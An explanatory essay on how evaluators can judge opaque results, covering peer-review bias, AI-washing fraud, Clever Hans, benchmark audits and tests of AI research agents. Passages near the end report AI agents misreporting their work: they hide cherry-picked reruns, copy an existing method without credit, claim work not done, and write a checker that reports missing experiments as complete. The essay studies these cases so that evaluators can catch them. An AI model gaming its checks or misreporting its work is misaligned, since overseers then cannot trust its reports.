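By this measure, close reviewers favoured applicants whose work they knew, but they were also better at telling which of those applicants were good. Li's estimate of this advantage was over 50 per cent in the 2013 draft, while Gallo and colleagues cite a later version in which closeness strengthened the link between quality and funding by 30 per cent. Li concluded that the benefits of expertise slightly outweighed the bias, and the draft estimated that ignoring these connections would lower the quality of NIH-funded research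 by 2 to 3 per cent.

| Study | What counted as close | Did reviewers know the applicant? | Effect of being close |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boudreau and colleagues | Reviewer's papers had similar keywords | No | Lower scores |
| Gallo and colleagues | Reviewer claimed expertise in the subject | Yes | Lower scores |
| Li | Reviewer had cited the applicant | Yes | Better chance of funding, and better judgement of quality |

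The results conflict less than they seem to, because the first two studies measured how close reviewers were to the subject, while Li measured how close they were to the applicant. Someone who has cited an applicant has already found her work useful, and can speak up for her when the committee meets. Gallo and colleagues' reviewers also knew the applicants' names, but they worked alone, and the experts among them were still harsher. However, expertise made less difference to their scores when the applicant was senior, perhaps because an expert who knows an applicant's record is more willing to overlook a weak section.

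### Whose praise predicts success

*Expert predictions and errors in research funding decisions* (Franzoni, Guerini and Stanaj, 2024) came closer to testing who gives too much credit. It analysed 16,636 individual evaluations of 5,769 proposals to the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a very large private funder, and tracked the funded projects for at least five years. Specialists' scores predicted how many papers and citations a project would produce, but non-specialists' scores did not.

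The specialists still made large mistakes, almost always by scoring proposals too high. They were usually right about the proposals they scored poorly, but the projects they scored very highly often disappointed. Franzoni and colleagues suggest several explanations, including that specialists overestimate the importance of their own subject or deliberately promote it, but they did not test these.

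They also looked at evaluators who had published in *Science* or *Nature*, the two most prestigious general journals. These evaluators had more influence over the foundation's funding decisions than their colleagues did, apparently because of their eminence, but their predictions were no better.

Committees can do better than these individual scores suggest. *Big names or big ideas* (Li and Agha, 2015) examined more than 130,000 grants that the NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. Even among scientists with similar records, grants with scores one standard deviation worse had 15 per cent fewer citations. But citations are an imperfect measure of quality, since a flawed paper like the 2016 civil-war study can still be influential.

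Outsiders gave the same anonymous proposals higher scores than specialists did, but excessive generosity is only part of the problem. In the Novo Nordisk data, outsiders' scores, high or low, predicted very little, so their enthusiasm should barely change our estimate of whether a project is good. Specialists' criticism deserves the most weight, and their praise deserves less, particularly if they already admire the applicant.

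Some of the specialists' strictness may also come from practice at reviewing rather than knowledge. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (2026) cites earlier research which found that people who review many applications are stricter and more reliable than people who review few. Even the outsiders in these studies were mostly accomplished scientists, so we can't assume that investors or journalists would err in the same direction or by the same amount.

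### Equations for the reviewers

Machine-learning researchers have accused their own field of exploiting reviewers' respect for mathematics. In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) criticized "mathiness", the use of mathematics to impress or confuse readers instead of making something clearer. The economist Paul Romer had coined the word for a similar problem in economics. Lipton recalled that early in his doctorate, an experienced colleague told him a paper needed more equations. The colleague was describing how reviewing worked, not recommending this as good science.

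One of their examples was the paper that introduced Adam, a very popular method for training neural networks. It included a theorem that the method would settle on a good answer, but the theorem covered a simpler type of problem than training neural networks, and other researchers later found a mistake in the proof. Adam is popular because it works well in practice, so a reviewer who liked it because of the theorem would have been right about the method but wrong about why it was good.

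Another example was one of Steinhardt's own papers. He and Lipton chose to criticise their own work and that of established researchers they admired, because junior researchers would have had more to lose and less chance to reply. They also said they were not trying to give a balanced view. Their examples show that good researchers did this, but not how often they did it or whether it worked.

There is little later evidence, and this charge was about reviewing in 2018. That year Dongyeop Kang and colleagues released PeerRead, a collection of papers and reviews, and found that having many theorems or equations was one of the features that helped a program predict which papers would be accepted. This could be because equations impress reviewers or because papers with more theory are better. In biology, Tim Fawcett and Andrew Higginson found in 2012 that papers received about 28 per cent fewer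 citations for each additional equation per page, so equations seem to put off some readers even if they help with reviewers.

A proper test would add an unnecessary theorem to some copies of a paper and randomly assign the copies to reviewers. Eriksson's experiment with a meaningless equation came close, but his participants were not reviewing for a conference where technical depth is a common criterion.

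### Start-ups with an AI label

Judging a method is harder for investors than for reviewers, because companies have good reasons to keep their methods secret. In 2019 the London investment firm MMC Ventures individually reviewed 2,830 European companies classed as AI start-ups. In about 40 per cent of cases, it found no evidence that AI was important to what the company offered. It also reported that AI start-ups raised 15 to 50 per cent more in their funding rounds than other software companies.

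Some headlines said that 40 per cent of Europe's AI start-ups didn't use AI, which is a stronger claim. A company could use some AI without depending on it, or depend on it without giving outsiders any evidence. Not all of these companies had lied about using AI, either. Websites that track start-ups had classified many of them as AI companies, and those that benefited from a wrong label had little reason to correct it.

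The finding shows that the AI label was a poor guide to whether a company used AI, but not that investors were fooled, since MMC didn't ask them what they believed. An investor may have found very little AI in a company and invested because the business was good. The extra funding doesn't prove that investors were fooled either, because companies that really used AI may have needed more money or had better prospects.

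### False claims about AI

Regulators say some companies have misled people about their AI. In March 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) settled with two investment advisers over what its chairman, Gary Gensler, called "AI washing". Delphia had advertised that it used machine learning and its clients' data to choose investments, but the SEC found that it did not have the abilities it claimed. Global Predictions had called itself the first regulated AI financial adviser. Delphia paid $225,000 and Global Predictions paid $175,000, without admitting or denying the findings.

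In April 2025 federal prosecutors in New York charged Albert Saniger, founder of the start-up Nate, with securities fraud and wire fraud. Nate's app let users buy things from any online shop with a single tap. Saniger had raised more than $40 million by telling investors that AI completed the purchases and that people stepped in only for unusual cases. Prosecutors alleged that the true automation rate was effectively zero, and that hundreds of contractors in the Philippines were filling in the order forms by hand. They also said he had restricted access to the company's automation figures and told staff to keep the overseas workers secret.

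An investor who tried the app would have seen the purchase go through, so testing the result could not have exposed the alleged fraud. The false claim was about the method, which mattered for the company's future costs. Software can handle a million more orders at little extra cost, but a company that relies on people has to pay them for every order. An investor could have checked the method by asking for records of how the app completed its orders, or by timing purchases to see whether they slowed down when the contractors were busy.

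The SEC made a similar finding in January 2025 about Presto Automation, which sold a voice system for taking orders at drive-through restaurants. Presto had said the system removed the need for human order-taking, but people had to help with the great majority of orders.

Fraud requires someone to deceive knowingly or at least recklessly, but people can give a result too much credit without anyone deceiving them, as happened with AM. Even the SEC's two 2024 settlements don't establish fraud in this sense, because the agency used rules that also cover careless statements.

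A victim of fraud need not have been a bad judge, because even a sensible investor will believe more than is true if a founder shows them false records that look genuine. We therefore can't use enforcement cases to measure how gullible investors are. We also can't use them to measure how common false claims are, because regulators bring only the cases they discover and think they can prove, and a start-up that lies and then succeeds may never attract their attention.

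### What the public thinks AI can do

Members of the public seldom have to judge a particular proof or company, but pollsters ask them what AI can do. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared the answers of 10,980 US adults with those of 1,334 employees of Anthropic, where the survey was run. In August 2026, both groups estimated when AI would be able to do each of eight tasks as well as a skilled professional, whether or not anyone would use it for that. The tasks ranged from writing a routine email to making a scientific discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize.

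The two groups largely agreed about the present, especially on the harder tasks. About a quarter of each thought that AI could already design, carry out and publish a scientific study, according to TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un’IA da Nobel entro il 2030*. They disagreed enormously about the future:

| Question | US adults | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be able to carry out a scientific study by 2027 | 38% | about 90% |
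| AI will be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| Share of their own work AI will be able to do by 2030 (average) | 28% | 75% |

(The last row covers only adults with jobs.)

Depending on the task, between 19 and 40 per cent of US adults thought AI would never be able to do it, compared with at most 2 per cent of the staff for any task.

The two groups agree about the present, but both could be wrong. Researchers could check by giving AI systems the same tasks, but the survey didn't do that. Nobody can yet say whether the public is underestimating what AI will be able to do in 2030 or the staff are overestimating it. The staff use the most advanced models every day and know how quickly they have improved, but they also chose to work at an AI company and would benefit if the optimists were right.

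TecnoAndroid reports that 56 per cent of Americans who regularly used AI at work expected it to manage at least seven of the eight tasks by 2030, compared with 28 per cent of those who had never tried it. The difference may be partly because people who expect a lot from AI are more likely to use it, so it does not show that using AI more would raise people's expectations. Even the figure for regular users was far below the staff's 96 per cent.

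The survey's methods probably also affect the size of the gap. Park (2026), in *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구*, a summary on a Korean programming forum, explains that the adults came from an opt-in online panel and that 12 to 21 per cent of them answered "don't know", depending on the question. The analysis excluded these people. Including them would have lowered the share of adults who expected a Nobel-level discovery from 39 per cent to between 31 and 34 per cent. The staff could skip a question but had no "don't know" option.

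Opinions can also change quickly. When the pollsters repeated the survey in September with 7,613 adults, the share expecting a Nobel-level discovery had risen from 39 to 44 per cent. Both surveys were done before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

### Why fear is not a low opinion

Many polls ask whether people like AI, trust it or worry about it, which doesn't measure how much capability they credit it with. Pew Research Center (2025), for example, found that AI experts were far more positive than the American public about AI's potential, including its effect on jobs. The public could think AI is less capable than experts do, or it could equally think AI is just as capable but expect other people to get the benefits.

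Fear of AI often depends on believing that it is very capable. Anthropic surveyed 51,993 Americans in late 2025, and The Decoder reports that 64 per cent worried that people would lose their jobs to AI, while 48 per cent named curing diseases such as cancer among their main hopes for it. AI can replace workers only if it can do their work, so workers who worry about this may think AI is more capable than workers who don't.

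The expectations survey supports this. People who thought AI would be able to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and this link was about equally strong among the public and the staff. Sacher and colleagues conclude that the two groups disagree much more about how capable AI will become than about how a capable AI would affect jobs.

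## Checks on opaque results and how well they work

Reviewers, investors and the public mostly judge what a result's producer has chosen to show them. A check gives them evidence that the producer did not choose, and each kind of check catches a different error. One of the best-documented checks is a test of a horse.

### Clever Hans

In the early 1900s Wilhelm von Osten, a retired teacher in Berlin, exhibited a horse called Clever Hans that answered questions by tapping a hoof. Hans seemed able to add, read, recognise musical notes and name the day of the week for a given date. In 1904 a commission of thirteen people, including a circus manager and the director of Berlin's zoo, correctly concluded that von Osten wasn't cheating.

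Oskar Pfungst, an assistant to the psychologist Carl Stumpf, then tried something simple. Von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so neither man knew the sum. They repeated each test with a sum they did know. As Pfungst, in *Clever Hans*, reported in 1907, the horse needed someone who knew the answer, and needed to see that person:

| Test | Right answers with help available | Right answers without it |
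|---|---|---|
| Adding two numbers (did the questioners know the sum?) | 29 of 31 | 3 of 31 |
| Counting balls (did the questioner know the number?) | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Tapping a number in large blinders (could Hans see the questioner?) | 89% of 56 | 2 of 35 |

Pfungst eventually spotted the cue. People leaned forward very slightly after asking a question, and Hans began to tap. When he reached the right number, they jerked their heads up a little, and he stopped. They made both movements without knowing it. Pfungst could make Hans fail by holding still, or get any answer he liked by moving on purpose.

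A horse that can add and a horse that watches the questioner will both do well when the questioner knows the sum. Years of successful shows therefore had a likelihood ratio of about 1 between the two explanations, however many people saw them. Only the whispered sums, whose answers the questioner didn't know, could separate the two explanations.

Pfungst's book also shows how such a check can go wrong. In the calendar test, Hans got 4 dates right out of 14 although the questioner did not know the answers. The horse's keeper, who was standing there, knew those four. Von Osten's own blinders were too small, and in a third of the tests with them nobody could tell whether Hans had peered round the edge. Hans got 72 per cent of those doubtful cases right, so anyone who counted them as "not seen" would conclude that he didn't need to see. A Berlin newspaper reported that Hans could answer in blinders.

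The same kind of check can confirm a surprising claim. In 2004 Juliane Kaminski and her colleagues tested Rico, a border collie whose owners said he knew more than 200 words. They put the objects in a different room from the owner, so nobody could guide the dog with a glance. Rico fetched the right object 37 times out of 40.

### Hiding the answer and the author

A person using an AI system can guide it to the right answer without meaning to, as von Osten did with his horse. If she knows the answer, she may question the wrong drafts and stop when the right one appears. The transcript she publishes then appears to show the system reasoning its way to the answer unaided. In a blind test, the user doesn't know the answer, and she decides beforehand how many drafts to allow and which one will count.

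In blind grading, the evaluator doesn't know who produced the work. In 2017 Andrew Tomkins, Min Zhang and William Heavlin reported an experiment at a computer science conference in which each paper had four reviewers, only two of whom could see the authors' names. Seeing the names roughly doubled the odds that a reviewer would recommend a paper from a leading technology company. Some of this preference may be fair, since a good record is evidence of quality. But an evaluator who wants to know whether a particular result is good should examine it before looking at the name.

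Neither precaution helps if the AI met the answer in its training data. That requires new questions.

### Problems that nobody has published

On 5 February 2026 eleven mathematicians released ten questions from their own unpublished research in *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026). They kept the answers encrypted at first so they could later show that they already had them. According to Scientific American's *Mathematicians issue a major challenge to AI* (2026), they were frustrated with companies that claimed mathematical results without being open about how they got them. United Nations University describes the questions as lemmas, or smaller steps in larger projects, from fields as different as symplectic geometry and numerical linear algebra. Each had a proof of about five pages or less.

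AI teams had about a week to work on the ten questions. OpenAI posted attempts at all ten and believes that at least five are probably correct. Google DeepMind reported that its system Aletheia solved six, though its experts disagreed about one of them. The two lists of claimed solutions together cover eight of the ten questions.

OpenAI had also thought its proof for problem 2 was probably correct, but changed its mind after reading the official commentary and other people's analysis. Its staff included capable mathematicians, which shows that a wrong proof can get past skilled reviewers who are sympathetic to it. The company had also interacted with its models by hand during the work, which makes it harder to tell how much the models did alone. Scientific American called the results mixed, because no model came close to solving all ten problems, and concluded that AI was not about to replace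 mathematicians. The February test was sound, but it measured only the models available at the time. Nine months later, Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis.

Ten questions are too few to measure a success rate precisely, and the question writers could only use problems they had already solved. Once the answers are public, they may end up in a later model's training data, so testers need to keep writing new questions.

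### Simple rivals and missing parts

Comparing a new method with a baseline, a simpler method it ought to beat, shows when a result is real but doesn't come from the impressive part of the system. In 2019 Maurizio Ferrari Dacrema, Paolo Cremonesi and Dietmar Jannach examined 18 neural-network methods for recommending products from papers at leading conferences. They could reproduce only seven with reasonable effort, and simple techniques, such as recommending what similar customers had bought, could often beat six of those. The original comparisons were mostly with other neural networks or with badly adjusted older methods.

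Removing part of a system, which researchers call ablation, helps show what produced the result. A system with ten components may need only one of them. In 2017 Gábor Melis and his colleagues showed that an older design for language models beat several newer ones when it was tuned as carefully, which suggests that much of the newer designs' apparent advantage came from tuning.

Testers can also remove part of the question. In one popular test, a program had to decide whether the second of two sentences followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Guessing scores about 33 per cent. In 2018 Suchin Gururangan and her colleagues hid the first sentence, which makes the task impossible to do properly, and a simple program still scored 67 per cent. The people who wrote the second sentences had left clues in them, often using words like "nobody" when they wanted a contradiction. Programs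 that scored well on the full test may have relied on these clues.

Ablation can mislead when two parts do the same job, because removing either one changes nothing and both look useless. It also requires access to the system's internals, which companies seldom give outsiders. An outsider who can only ask the system questions can still test it by hiding part of the question.

### Counting every attempt

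Medicine has the best evidence of what happens when researchers must commit to a main outcome in advance. In 2015 Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin compared large heart-disease trials funded by one American institute. Before 2000, 17 of 30 trials reported a significant benefit, compared with 2 of 25 after 2000, when researchers had to register their main outcome before starting. Other things also changed, including the standard of ordinary care, but treatments are unlikely to have suddenly become so much worse.

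AI developers can hide failures even more cheaply. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, point out that a developer can submit many AI-written papers to conferences and mention only the acceptances. Suppose each weak paper has a 10 per cent chance of getting in. The chance that at least one of twenty does is:

1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 0.88

The 10 per cent is invented, but conference decisions do involve a lot of luck. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, has twice had two committees judge the same papers. About half of the accepted papers would have been rejected on a second run. One acceptance is therefore weak evidence unless the developer also gives the number of submissions.

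An evaluator can rarely verify that a count is complete. The best protection is a public list of problems drawn up before anyone runs the system, such as Adamczewski and Bloom's list of 68 Erdős problems.

### When the test itself is broken

An audit checks a benchmark for faults. SWE-bench Verified, for instance, is a set of 500 real programming problems, and a model solves one if its code passes hidden tests. Three experts reviewed each problem before OpenAI released the set in 2024. Companies then used the scores for years to show progress.

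In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported an audit of 138 problems that one of its models often failed. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4 per cent, or about 82. Some tests required a function name that the problem description never mentioned, so correct programs failed. The rate for all 500 problems in the set is probably lower, because the audit covered only problems the model often failed, but the 82 faulty problems alone make up 16 per cent of the set.

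These faults made models look worse than they were, but another made them look better. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the auditors considered almost impossible, and in one case its reasoning included a detail from the software's later release notes. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could all reproduce parts of some official solutions from memory. Google's model did so for one problem when given only the problem's reference number. The score therefore reflected both skill and memory, in proportions that nobody can determine exactly.

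OpenAI recommended a newer set, SWE-Bench Pro, on which the best score rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. OpenAI then audited that set too, and its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of the problems are broken and withdraws the recommendation. If only 70 per cent of the problems are sound, at least 10 points of an 80 per cent score must come from broken ones. A model could well earn those points, because some of the broken problems have tests that accept incomplete solutions.

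OpenAI competes on these benchmarks, so it is not a neutral auditor, but it published examples that other programmers can inspect. An evaluator should probably worry more about the benchmarks that nobody has audited. As with data leakage in scientific papers, the faults became obvious only when someone examined the files.

### Looking closely at AI research

Several groups combined these checks in 2026 to test whether AI agents, models that can run programs and work for hours or days on their own, can do scientific research.

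*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI gave two models 3,000 hours of computing on graphics chips and told them to invent a better way to train an AI model. Epoch AI compared the results with SDPO, a method developed by humans in which a model learns from its own mistakes. The two models had not seen SDPO and could not use the internet.

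On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35 per cent of the human method's gain. But it was slow, and some of the improvement came from rerunning nearly identical training and keeping the lucky results. After correcting for both, Epoch put the figure at 15 per cent. Claude Fable 5's method brought no real improvement.

Anyone who read only the two reports would have given the work far too much credit. Fable 5's working notes described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its report mentioned them only in passing. Sol's report left out its reruns entirely. Both reports described their methods at length as if they were new, although the methods drew on existing work and had little effect. Epoch could correct this impression because it had the full record of every run.

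Newer models came out before Epoch had finished, and their training data probably included descriptions of SDPO. GPT-6 Astra scored highest, but it had searched the starting code for "SDPO" and then built a partial copy without mentioning the source. This test involved only one human method, so we can't infer from it how the models would do on others.

Kirgis and colleagues gave an agent the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. The papers' original authors then reviewed what the agent wrote. On a scale from 1 to 6, they gave one of the agent's papers a 2 and the other a 1. The agent had done all the engineering, reviewed the literature well and proposed sensible ideas, but it dropped its best ideas after small, weak experiments and presented the failures as findings.

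These reviewers' criticism is valuable because they knew their subject better than almost anyone. However, their grading was not blind, because they knew that an AI had written the papers, and they also had their own favoured approaches. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* acknowledges that two of the project's leaders are known for a particular position on how fast AI will improve itself. The researchers published most of the material and plan to invite people who disagree with them to join the next study. A repeat of one experiment with a different model failed in much the same ways.

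*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested more agents on more subjects. Ten scientists, mostly from American national laboratories, suggested 15 follow-ups to published or forthcoming papers and listed what a good one must contain. Nine agents each wrote one paper on every follow-up. None of the 135 papers met every condition, and 114 failed a check for honesty. In 68 of them, the agent claimed to have done work it had not.

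The zero overstates the failure, because a paper failed if it missed a single item, and 128 lacked some required file or record. If we accept papers that met 90 per cent of the scientific conditions, 4 of GPT-6 Astra's 15 succeed. The finding about honesty holds up better, because 104 papers would still fail at 90 per cent. However, the grader was GPT-6 Astra, which was also the best performer, and it may have graded its own papers too leniently.

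One of the failures would fool most evaluators. Claude Fable 5 planned a set of experiments but left four out of the program that ran them. It then wrote a second program to confirm that everything was finished, and copied the list of experiments from the first. The checker had no independent source for the total, so it reported 41 out of 41 complete despite the four missing experiments.

### Whether explanations help

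People often ask for an explanation when they don't understand a result. In *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025) warn that a true explanation can leave out embarrassing details. A bank could truthfully tell a rejected applicant that a higher income would have changed the decision, without mentioning that being a man would have changed it too.

Experiments show that even honest explanations can do harm. In 2021 Gagan Bansal and his colleagues had people judge product reviews and answer law-school admission questions with advice from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. The advice helped, but adding explanations did not help further and made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong. In the same year Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and her colleagues had people estimate apartment prices with a simple model. Those who could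 see how the model worked were better at predicting its estimates but worse at noticing when it made a large mistake, apparently because they had too much to look at.

Training can make this worse. Jiaxin Wen and his colleagues (2024) further trained a language model on human approval. Its answers to questions about a long passage became no more accurate, but it argued for them better, and people with little time to check became 24 percentage points more likely to accept the wrong ones.

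Other experiments found a benefit when the AI supported its answer with something easy to check. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) used mazes in which an AI suggested the exit. Checking the suggestion in a big maze is tedious, so people tended to accept it. When the AI also drew its route, they accepted fewer wrong answers, since a route to the wrong exit has to cross a wall somewhere. In a 2024 study by Akbir Khan and colleagues, two AI models argued for opposite answers to questions about a story that the judge hadn't read. The models could support their claims with quotations that a program confirmed were genuine. Human judges chose the right answer 88 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent without help.

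An explanation is useful when it makes a wrong answer easier to catch. The drawn route and the confirmed quotations do this, but a fluent paragraph about why the answer is right usually doesn't. Evaluators should ask for a prediction, a worked example or a source they can look up. Computer-checked proofs are the extreme case, because a machine can test the "explanation" completely.

### Whether AI can judge for us

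If people can't follow a result, perhaps another AI can. That depends a great deal on the question.

AI did fairly well at finding specific faults. In the SWE-Bench Pro audit, an automated filter flagged 286 problems as possibly broken, and "not broken" was never the engineers' most common verdict on a flagged problem. The engineers reviewed only flagged problems, so we don't know how many faults the filter missed. The AI reviewers in Kirgis and colleagues' study also raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. But they mixed the fatal ones in with minor complaints, and the agent responded by adding caveats.

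Those reviewers also disagreed with one another. The agent's own reviewer rejected every draft, while an outside tool from Stanford recommended accepting some early ones, and the agents cited that recommendation in their final reports. As Kirgis and colleagues note, a reviewer that rejects every paper would have been right about both of these, so two bad papers can't show whether the strict reviewers could tell good papers from bad ones.

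In TASTE, Baig, Joren and Benton (August 2026) asked models to choose the better proposal in each of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals, which included both good and bad work. The best model agreed with the experts' choice 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing and an estimated 77 per cent for human judges. With only 92 pairs, 60 per cent is barely distinguishable from luck. In November, Sarah Wang reran the test with three newer models in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*. Two scored close to 50 per cent and one scored below it.

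So newer models, which are better at mathematics and programming, were no better at this. The experts' choices may be partly a matter of fashion, and the 77 per cent figure means that people disagree about them too. The models' performance is still a poor basis for letting one decide what to fund. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found similar problems in Epoch AI's tests of models on its own office work. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, and the models preferred their own output to better work by people.

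An evaluator can reasonably ask an AI whether the numbers in a report match the data files, then look at any mismatches it finds. Asking it whether the research is important is much less likely to help.

### An order of questions

An evaluator who can't follow a method can still put these checks in order, starting with those that take the least effort. Suppose a start-up says its AI predicts which factory pumps will fail in the coming month with 96 per cent accuracy, and an investor wants to know if that is impressive.

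1. **What would have to be true for this to matter?** The start-up tested one factory's old records. The investor cares about other factories and future months, so even a perfect score on the old records would not be enough.

2. **How well would a simple rule do?** The test covered 2,000 pumps, and 100 of them failed. Saying that no pump will ever fail is therefore 95 per cent accurate. A better measure is how many failures the system caught. It flagged 100 pumps and 60 of them failed, so it missed 40 failures and raised 40 false alarms. Flagging the 100 oldest pumps would have caught 35.

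3. **Could the system have seen the answer?** The records include orders for spare parts, and clerks often entered these after a breakdown. The investor asks the company to remove that column and train the system again. It now catches 45.

4. **How many versions did they try?** The company admits to 30, and it reported the one that did best on these same pumps. The 45 is probably too high as well, though nobody can say by how much.

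5. **What happens on new cases that the company didn't choose?** The investor finds another factory with 1,000 pumps. The company hands over a sealed list of 50 before the month begins, and the engineers who record failures never see it. Fifty pumps fail.

6. **Can someone independent check a specific part of the explanation?** The company says its system detects worn bearings. An engineer of the investor's choosing opens ten flagged pumps and ten others, without knowing which are which, and finds worn bearings in six of the flagged ones and two of the rest.

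| Test | Failures caught by the AI | Failures caught by flagging the oldest pumps |
|---|---|---|
| Company's original test | 60 of 100 | 35 of 100 |
| Without the spare-parts column | 45 of 100 | 35 of 100 |
| New factory, sealed list | 20 of 50 | 17 of 50 |

The system may be slightly better than going by age, but a difference of three pumps could easily be luck. It would take several hundred failures to be reasonably sure. The bearing results are encouraging, though ten pumps of each kind are too few to prove much. The investor might sensibly pay for a longer trial at several factories, but she shouldn't pay what the company would be worth if its system caught 60 of every 100 failures.
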